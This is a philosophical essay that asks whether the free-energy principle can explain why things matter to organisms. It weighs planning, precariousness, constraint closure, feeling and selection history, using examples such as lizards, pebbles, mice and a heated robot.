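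A fixed set of viable states also fits some organisms badly. A tadpole would soon die in the dry places where the adult frog can live. Chollat-Namy and Montévil argue in *What Drives the Brain?* (2025) that living systems balance a tendency towards stability with a tendency to vary, and that becoming disorganised lets them reorganise in ways nobody could have listed in advance. A modeller could deal with the tadpole by assigning probabilities to whole life histories, but this would cover only changes the modeller already knew about.

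Even a good list of an organism's viable states would not explain why leaving them is bad for the organism. A pebble also persists only within a range of temperatures and melts if it gets hot enough, but nobody thinks melting is bad for the pebble. If dying is bad for a lizard, the reason must be something about the lizard besides its ceasing to exist.

### Norms from self-supervision

Hohwy thinks existence can provide a norm, at least for systems that organise themselves. In *The self-evidencing agent*, he uses "self-evidencing" for the way a system's model of the world explains its observations, which in turn become evidence for the model. He argues that self-evidencing connects a description of what an agent does to a standard for what it should do, and he applies the idea to preferences and values.

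He wants to explain how a system can make a mistake by its own standards. Suppose a lizard runs from a curved stick as it would from a snake. We want to say the lizard was wrong, but if we know only what makes it run, we could equally say that it was detecting "snakes or curved sticks" and got it right. A teacher could label each case for the lizard, but then the standard would be the teacher's.

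Hohwy's solution is to take as the standard the belief that Bayes' rule would give from the system's own model and evidence. The lizard cannot calculate that belief exactly and can only adjust its states by something like trial and error, reducing its free energy on average over time. Its belief at any given moment may therefore be far from the one it should have. It does not need a further rule requiring it to reduce free energy because, for Hohwy, doing so is part of what it is for such a system to exist.

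This gives Hohwy a way to distinguish lizards from pebbles. A system that has to work towards the correct belief can be mistaken, but the pebble can't, because the derivation defines its belief about the air as the correct one. This difference is relevant if caring requires the possibility of getting things wrong.

But a standard for belief does not measure how well a life is going. A hungry animal that correctly infers that it is hungry has made no mistake, and the agents that sought holes may have reasoned well. To say that hunger is bad for the animal, we need a standard for the states it should be in. On Hohwy's account, this standard comes from the states that the system expects to occupy, given that it exists. The account can count a cold night or a missed meal as a departure from those states, since surprise may rise for a while as long as it stays low on average. It is less clear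 that a whole life of deprivation would count as a departure, unless something other than the animal's own history determines what it expects.

Self-supervision does not remove the difficulty. The agents on the frozen lake developed their preferences without a teacher labelling the right answers. Hohwy could reply that they are not fully self-supervised, because a programmer designed how they learn. That may be a good reason to deny that their preferences are their own, but it appeals to an agent's origins, which we can't infer from its low average surprise.

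### Is the demand for more a mistake?

All these objections rest on the assumption that caring is more than settling into a pattern and returning to it when disturbed. A deflationary answer is that caring differs from this only in degree.

Suppose we line up a pendulum, a thermostat, a bacterium, a lizard and a person. Each deals with more kinds of disturbance than the one before it, and no step obviously adds a new ingredient. Ashby held that the trivial cases differ from the interesting ones only in scale. On this view, a lizard cares about warmth because it reaches warmth by many routes, learns new ones and gives up food to stay warm. Someone who still asks whether warmth *really* matters to it may be making the same mistake as someone who understands how an organism feeds, grows and reproduces but still asks what makes it alive.

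The deflationary answer has much in its favour. We judge what animals care about by how hard and how flexibly they pursue it. Evolution also produced caring creatures by small steps from creatures that presumably did not care, so we should expect borderline cases. A deflationist can also greatly weaken the argument about pebbles by replying that a pebble has so little of what makes up caring that using the word would be misleading, like calling a molehill a mountain.

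Differences of degree need a scale, however. If the scale is complexity or foresight, the control centre near Reading ranks above the bacterium and perhaps above the lizard. A deflationist could accept this and call our reluctance to agree a prejudice in favour of living things. That reply is consistent, but it gives up the ordinary judgements that made the deflationary answer attractive.

Some deflationists may want to go further and say that nothing really matters to anything, which would complete Ashby's project of removing purpose. They cannot then keep talk of purposes on the grounds that it is useful, because a description is useful only to someone with purposes.

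The possibility of lasting failure is a harder problem for the idea that caring is just a great deal of settling. On the physical account, a system's preferences follow from where it ends up, however complicated its behaviour becomes. To fail for most of its life, a system needs something that keeps its target fixed while its circumstances change, such as a stored preference or a bodily need. The deflationist may be right that many small steps could produce this without any mysterious ingredient. But it is a difference in how the system is organised, and making a pendulum more elaborate would not produce it. The robot in the cold cellar already has a stored target that it never reaches, so a consistent deflationist should probably say that the cellar is, to a very small degree, bad for the robot.

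## What would make a preference the system's own?

Most of us would resist the idea that the cellar is bad for the robot. A programmer set its preference for warmth at 0.9 and could as easily have set it at 0.1, in which case the robot would be thriving there. The target stored in the robot seems to be the programmer's. A lizard's preference for warmth seems to be its own, perhaps because the lizard plans, because it would fall apart if it stopped working to stay alive, because it feels the cold, or because its ancestors survived by seeking warmth.

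If one of these conditions follows from the free-energy principle, the principle may explain caring after all. Otherwise, the condition has to come from biology or philosophy, and it may provide most of the explanation without the principle.

### Clocks on a beam

Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, look for what separates living things from the many other systems with Markov blankets. Their non-living example is a pair of pendulum clocks hanging from a movable beam. Christiaan Huygens noticed in the seventeenth century that such clocks fall into step, because each clock moves the beam slightly and the beam then moves the other clock.

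Kirchhoff and colleagues treat the beam as a blanket and each pendulum as a generative model of the other. If the clocks settle into swinging in opposite directions, as Huygens's did, anyone who sees one pendulum on the left knows that the other is on the right. Each clock then carries ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of information about which side the other is on, compared with none when they swing independently. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this "mere active inference". (The beam is a doubtful blanket in the steady-state sense. When the clocks push in opposite directions it hardly moves, so its present state reveals almost nothing about either pendulum, yet each pendulum still reveals where the other is.)

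On this account, living things perform "adaptive active inference". They model how their future depends on what they do and choose the course of action with the lowest expected free energy. Pendulums that could do this would jump from beam to beam, looking for one whose tiny movements revealed another pendulum.

Planning changes behaviour. Suppose a lizard is on ground that will stay warm for one more hour and then turn cold. A distant rock will stay warm all afternoon, but reaching it takes an hour in the cold. With the usual preferences, a warm hour carries 0.105 nats of surprise and a cold one 2.303. A lizard that looks one hour ahead will stay where it is. Over three hours, the surprise totals 4.711 nats for staying and 2.513 for leaving, so a lizard that looks that far ahead will set off.

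But both lizards have the same preference. If we swapped the two numbers, the second lizard would pursue the cold with equal foresight. Planning helps a system get what it prefers, but doesn't make the preference any more the system's own.

It is also unclear whether planning follows from Kirchhoff and colleagues' premises. They argue that living things keep important quantities within bounds, and must therefore have a model that extends into the future. But a thermostat keeps a room's temperature within bounds by responding only to the present temperature. To get from regulation to planning, we need a further premise about how hard the surroundings are to cope with. *A tale of two densities* (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston, 2019) makes policy selection central to active inference and treats perception as one stage of it. That makes planning a feature of one family of models rather than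 of the free-energy principle itself, which also covers clocks.

If the test for caring is whether a system plans, clocks, pebbles and the Watt governor would fail it. A bacterium that merely tumbles less when sugar is rising would probably fail too. Chess programs and the control centre of an electricity grid would pass it.

Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest that the ultimate aim of adaptive active inference is, "perhaps counterintuitively", to become like a pendulum, in a world so predictable that nothing is left to decide. They mention the sea squirt, which attaches itself to a suitable spot and then digests its own brain. People never reach this state, they suggest, because other people are too hard to predict. But a settled sea squirt still has to eat. If anything was at stake for it while it was searching, the same thing is still at stake after it settles, so planning can't have been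 what put it at stake.

### Things that infer their own actions

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* describes "strange" things, which are meant to be closer to agents. A thing is strange if it is large enough for random fluctuations to average out and its active states affect its internal states only through its senses. Its internal states can then encode beliefs about its own actions as well as its surroundings.

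A further result in the paper connects this to planning. When fluctuations are negligible, the surprise of a course of action equals its expected free energy, so a thing's most likely actions look as if it had chosen them to reach preferred outcomes and gain information. If the proof holds, the appearance of planning follows from the physics, given these assumptions about noise and about which parts influence which.

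The paper's example of a fish shows how little this implies about ownership. To an observer, the fish seems to be searching for food. The fish believes it is "propelled through water in a fortuitous and benevolent way" that brings food to its mouth. It infers the movement without recognising that it is the one swimming. According to the paper, recognising that would take a more elaborate model, perhaps one that included beliefs about uncertainty.

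The definition also seems to include an ordinary thermostat. Its metal strip bends with the air temperature and switches a heater, which affects the strip only by warming the air. If the strip follows the air temperature closely enough, its bending carries information about what the heater has been doing. The paper allows that such behaviour can be "so elemental as to be trivial", with a thermostat as the example, and is deliberately vague about how far ahead a strange thing must look. Requiring a long enough horizon would exclude the thermostat, but only by making planning the test again.

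### Systems that would fall apart

The enactive approach to the mind starts from the idea that living things have to keep producing themselves. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) explain that an autonomous system, on this approach, is a network of processes in which each process makes at least one other possible and depends on at least one other. The network is precarious because its processes would break down without this mutual support.

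To see what precariousness adds, compare three things that stay at about 37 °C, with the same small fluctuations.

| Thing | If its own heating stops | If we try to restart the heating a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in a room at 37 °C | It has none, so nothing changes | Nothing changes |
| Brick with an electric heater in a room at 17 °C | It cools to 17 °C | It warms up again |
| Mouse in a room at 17 °C | It cools, dies and decays | There is nothing left to restart |

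Under normal conditions, the three have the same distribution of temperatures, and so the same steady-state preference for 37 °C. A fuller description would separate the first brick from the heated brick and the mouse, because heat constantly flows out of those two. The last column separates the mouse from the heated brick. The mouse's warmth helps to maintain the tissues that produce it, whereas the heater stays intact even if it is left cold all winter.

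This gives a plausible sense in which the preference is the mouse's own, since the mouse would soon die if it stopped keeping warm. The robot in the cellar is like the heated brick, because we could switch it off in November and on again in spring without destroying it.

Precariousness by itself distinguishes only being alive from being dead, but a cold night can be bad even for a mouse that survives it. Enactive theorists therefore add adaptivity. When an adaptive system drifts towards the limits of what it can survive, it acts to reverse the drift before it reaches them. A chilled mouse is worse off than a warm one because it is closer to those limits, and it shivers in response.

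Nave prefers a related idea, constraint closure. According to the podcast Brain Inspired, which interviewed Nave about it, the idea comes from *Biological Autonomy*, a 2015 book by Álvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, and earlier writers such as Robert Rosen and Stuart Kauffman had versions of it. A constraint is a structure that channels a process without being used up by it. A mouse's blood vessels, for example, direct the flow of blood, and an afternoon's flow barely changes them. Over months, though, the vessel walls wear out, and cells rebuild them with oxygen and nutrients that the blood delivers. Constraints are closed when they depend on one another in this way for their upkeep.

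Precariousness is too easy to satisfy without this emphasis on structure. A candle flame melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and if the flame goes out, the process doesn't restart. But the flame doesn't make its wick, so constraint closure plausibly excludes candles, along with thermostats, control centres (which engineers repair) and every robot that relies on a workshop.

The self-maintenance account includes trees and bacteria, so it seems to explain having needs rather than caring. A harder problem is that animals pursue things that don't help them stay alive. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. If a salmon cares about anything on that journey, it isn't its own survival. People also form habits that sustain themselves at the body's expense. Kiverstein and colleagues give the example of smoking, which itself satisfies the enactive definition of autonomy because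 the habit depends on regular repetition and the repetition depends on the habit. The smoker then has two self-maintaining networks with opposite requirements, and the definition doesn't settle which network's requirements count as the smoker's own preferences.

In the transcript of Brain Inspired's interview *BI 242 Kathryn Nave*, Nave partly answers this by suggesting that creatures start by trying to survive and then have to deal with others whose survival is tied to theirs or conflicts with it. Through this negotiation, they develop an idea of a reality beyond their own needs. This might explain how people come to care about more than staying alive, but it is less convincing for salmon.

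### Can a theory of stability describe precariousness?

Friston has long claimed that the free-energy principle covers self-production, or autopoiesis, the idea from which the enactive approach developed. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) argued that any system with a Markov blanket and a settled long-run distribution will appear to preserve itself, "leading to homoeostasis and a simple form of autopoiesis". But the heated brick preserves its temperature without producing any part of itself, so this derivation seems to capture something weaker than self-production.

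One can certainly write equations for a system that rebuilds itself. Let m be the amount of working machinery in a cell, and let

rate of change of m = 2.5m² / (1 + m²) − m

The first term is repair, which itself requires machinery, and the second is decay. The two balance at m = 2, where the cell is healthy, and at m = 0, where it is dead. They also balance at m = 0.5, but that balance is unstable. A cell knocked down to m = 1 recovers, because repair is then 1.25 and decay is 1, but in a cell knocked down to 0.4, m falls to 0.

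The free-energy framework allows such a flow, but runs into difficulty over what the cell prefers. If we add random shocks and death is permanent, a shock will eventually kill the cell, so the only distribution that never changes puts all of its probability on zero. On the physical account, that distribution defines what the system prefers, which implies that every precarious system prefers to be dead.

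The path version of the principle avoids this result, but it implies that a cell starting at 0.4 "prefers" to go on dying, because that is its most likely trajectory. A modeller could instead use the distribution of cells that are still alive, which does peak near 2 if the shocks are small. That gives the answer we wanted because we chose to count only survivors.

So the framework can represent that a system is precarious, but it cannot by itself represent that the system has something to lose. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* lists as an open question whether autopoiesis can be understood as the building of a Markov blanket on a slow timescale.

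Kiverstein and colleagues sketch how free-energy models might do better. They give each process in the network its own Markov blanket. One process supports another when its active states produce the sensory states the other needs to keep going. If every process does this for some other, the whole network maintains itself. This is partly a reply to Nave, who objected that organisms constantly replace their material, so we have to know how an organism is organised before we can draw a blanket around it.

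They admit that the sketch is informal. It also assumes that a process starts to break down when its sensory states become improbable, which doesn't follow from the mathematics. A pebble's surface may reach a temperature it has reached only once in a century without any harm to the pebble. For a cell, some improbable states are fatal and others are harmless. Precariousness makes the difference, so the model includes it as a premise.

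Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer make a broader objection, which Kiverstein and colleagues report. If a system keeps returning to the same steady state, its past eventually stops affecting it. But organisms are shaped by their past, and some of the changes they undergo require a new description. When a caterpillar becomes a moth, for example, it gains wings, and a model of the caterpillar has no variable for wing position. Di Paolo and his co-authors hold that adaptivity itself consists of such changes. An organism avoids danger by changing how it is coupled to its surroundings, and therefore what it can do. If they are right, the steady-state assumption fails exactly when the organism is looking after itself.

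Kiverstein and colleagues agree that adaptive acts happen in such transitions. They reply that an agent that balances exploiting what it knows against exploring must be "metastable", wandering between patterns of activity without settling in any. Such an agent can learn, and its past actions affect what it does next. This is a good answer to the charge that anything the principle describes must, like a pendulum, have no memory. It doesn't answer the point about wings, because wandering among patterns the model already contains is different from acquiring a new variable.

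They also argue that a system can break the theory's assumptions for a time and still conform to them on average. The same reply is meant to answer Aguilera and colleagues, whose calculations left little room for an animal to affect its surroundings without being equally affected in return. Agency seems to require that asymmetry. But an idealised model is only as good as its fit to what we want to explain. We can easily predict the mouse's average temperature over a year without knowing what it did on the night it nearly froze, yet if the mouse cares about anything, we would expect its behaviour that night to show it.

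### Feeling as a measure of success

Many people would say that warmth matters to a lizard because being cold feels bad. Several researchers have tried to connect feeling to free energy. The neuroscientist Anil Seth holds that emotions and moods are perceptions of the body's condition, which the brain uses to keep the body alive. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms argues that feeling is the most basic form of consciousness, and that it lets an animal register how well it is meeting its needs when its automatic responses are not enough. Kiverstein and colleagues cite quantitative models, including one by Casper Hesp and colleagues, in which falling free energy corresponds to feeling good and rising free energy to feeling bad.

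If a chilled lizard warms up over ten minutes and its free energy falls from 2.303 nats to 0.105, the rate is about 0.22 nats a minute. When it has been warm for an hour, the rate is zero. This fits the common experience that relief is intense and then fades. It fits badly with chronic pain, because someone whose pain has not changed for years also has a rate of zero and should feel neither good nor bad. Hesp and colleagues can accommodate this case more easily, because they tie feeling to an agent's confidence in its own plans and let the agent keep a running estimate of how it is doing, which can stay low.

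The proposal adds feeling, which the other conditions lack. If cold feels bad to a lizard, hardly anyone would ask for further proof that warmth matters to it. But a fall in free energy doesn't imply a feeling. When a pebble that has been in the sun cools towards its usual temperature after dark, its free energy falls on average, yet we have no reason to think it feels pleasure. Requiring the system to use the rate of change in its free energy to guide what it does would exclude the pebble, but a short computer program can meet that requirement.

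Someone who accepts these theories can say that free energy explains when an animal feels good or bad, and how strongly. That would be a substantial achievement, but it would leave open why the animal feels anything at all. We need to explain that if we say that warmth matters because of how it feels.

Feeling may also be too narrow a test of whether a preference is the system's own. A parent who makes a will cares about what happens to the children after the parent dies and can no longer feel anything, and still cares about it while asleep.

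### What ancestors were selected for

Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan explain a trait's biological purpose by its history. A heart's purpose is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. Similarly, a lizard's tendency to seek warmth exists because earlier lizards that sought warmth digested their food and left more young.

Selection history provides the fixed standard that steady-state preferences lack. If a lizard spends its whole life in a cold box, its mechanism for regulating temperature never achieves what it was selected for, however usual the cold becomes. On this account, the standard is also the lizard's own, since no programmer chose it.

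Kirchhoff and colleagues claim that the free-energy principle covers this history. They describe natural selection as a form of Bayesian model selection and give the example of an inquisitive creature that falls into a river and drowns. After a few generations of such accidents, its relatives keep away from riverbanks, as though they had a prior belief that creatures like them are not found in water.

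The arithmetic of natural selection does match that of Bayesian updating. If half of a population of lizards seeks warmth, and the warmth-seekers leave three offspring for every two left by the rest, their share in the next generation is 0.6. Bayes' rule gives the same figure for a hypothesis with a prior of 0.5 and evidence that favours it by three to two.

But the numbers in Bayes' rule are probabilities of observations, whereas in natural selection they count offspring. Selection would minimise free energy only if the animals that leave the most young were those with the least surprising lives. The salmon's last journey is a counterexample if we measure surprise against the rest of its life. If we measure it against what is typical of successful salmon, the journey is unsurprising. A free-energy model can then describe the result of selection, but it takes its standard, reproductive success,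 from the theory of evolution.

Donald Davidson's thought experiment, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of a person, raises a problem for any view of this kind. A lizard created this way would shiver and run for the sun, and if real lizards mind the cold, it is hard to believe that this one wouldn't. Yet it has no ancestors, so nothing in it was selected for anything. Defenders can reply that such accidents never happen and that biology needn't account for them. That reply is reasonable for a theory of what hearts are for, but less so for a theory of what matters to an animal now.

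Selection also gives purposes to too many things, including kidneys, which have functions but don't care about anything. And what a preference was selected for can differ from what its owner wants. People who use contraception, for example, may care a great deal about their work or their friends while defeating the purpose their desires evolved to serve.

### Artificial agents

Kiverstein and colleagues are interested in these conditions partly because they want to know how to build an artificial agent to which things matter. A robot that continually rebuilds its own body has proved very hard to make. They favour an alternative from the enactive literature, which is to build agents with self-sustaining habits and let the upkeep of those habits determine what is good or bad for the agent.

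Their main example is a simulated bacterium by Tschantz and colleagues that chooses between running and tumbling by minimising expected free energy. It tumbles as long as tumbling gives it new information and runs when running is expected to bring more food. They conclude that minimising expected free energy "could serve as an intrinsic norm for an artificial agent". They then acknowledge an objection that largely undermines this conclusion. The simulation may model autonomy without being autonomous, because it has no body and exchanges no matter or energy with anything.

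Whether the objection succeeds depends on what we think caring requires. A simulated calculator really does calculate, and planning is like calculation, so if planning were enough for caring, a program could care. Precariousness is more like a storm, which makes nothing wet when it is simulated. When the simulated bacterium starves, the computer's circuits are in no danger, and we can run the program again. A habit that a programmer can save to a disk and reload is likewise no more precarious than the heated brick.

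Kiverstein and colleagues mention a further argument, from Froese and Taguchi, that meaning cannot make a difference to an agent whose simulated world is fully deterministic. This argument seems weaker, because we wouldn't conclude that nothing had ever mattered to us if physics turned out to be deterministic.

### Does the free-energy description still explain anything?

None of the conditions seems sufficient alone. The most promising combination is a need that comes from the organism's own upkeep and something inside the organism that registers how well the need is being met and changes the organism's behavior. A cold mouse has both, and feeling may be how it registers how well the need is being met. Evolution explains how mice came to have this arrangement, and perhaps why salmon have one that serves their young.

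We can test what free energy contributes by imagining a robot mouse that follows the same active inference model as a real one. It has the same preference for 37 °C, with the same precision, and builds the same nests at the same temperatures. The model explains much about both, and can predict how long each will search for bedding before settling down and how much food each will give up for a warmer spot. But it can't explain why the cold is bad for the mouse and not for the robot, because it is the same model in both cases. The cold is bad for the mouse because it stops the chemistry that maintains the mouse's body.

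The free-energy description therefore describes caring, but the added condition of precariousness explains it. The description can still be useful, just as an economist's model of a household budget can explain what a family buys without explaining why they need to eat. The principle would explain more if someone could derive precariousness from it, by showing that anything that meets its conditions must also rebuild the structures that keep it going. The pebble meets the strictest of those conditions and rebuilds nothing, so such a proof would have to start from different conditions.
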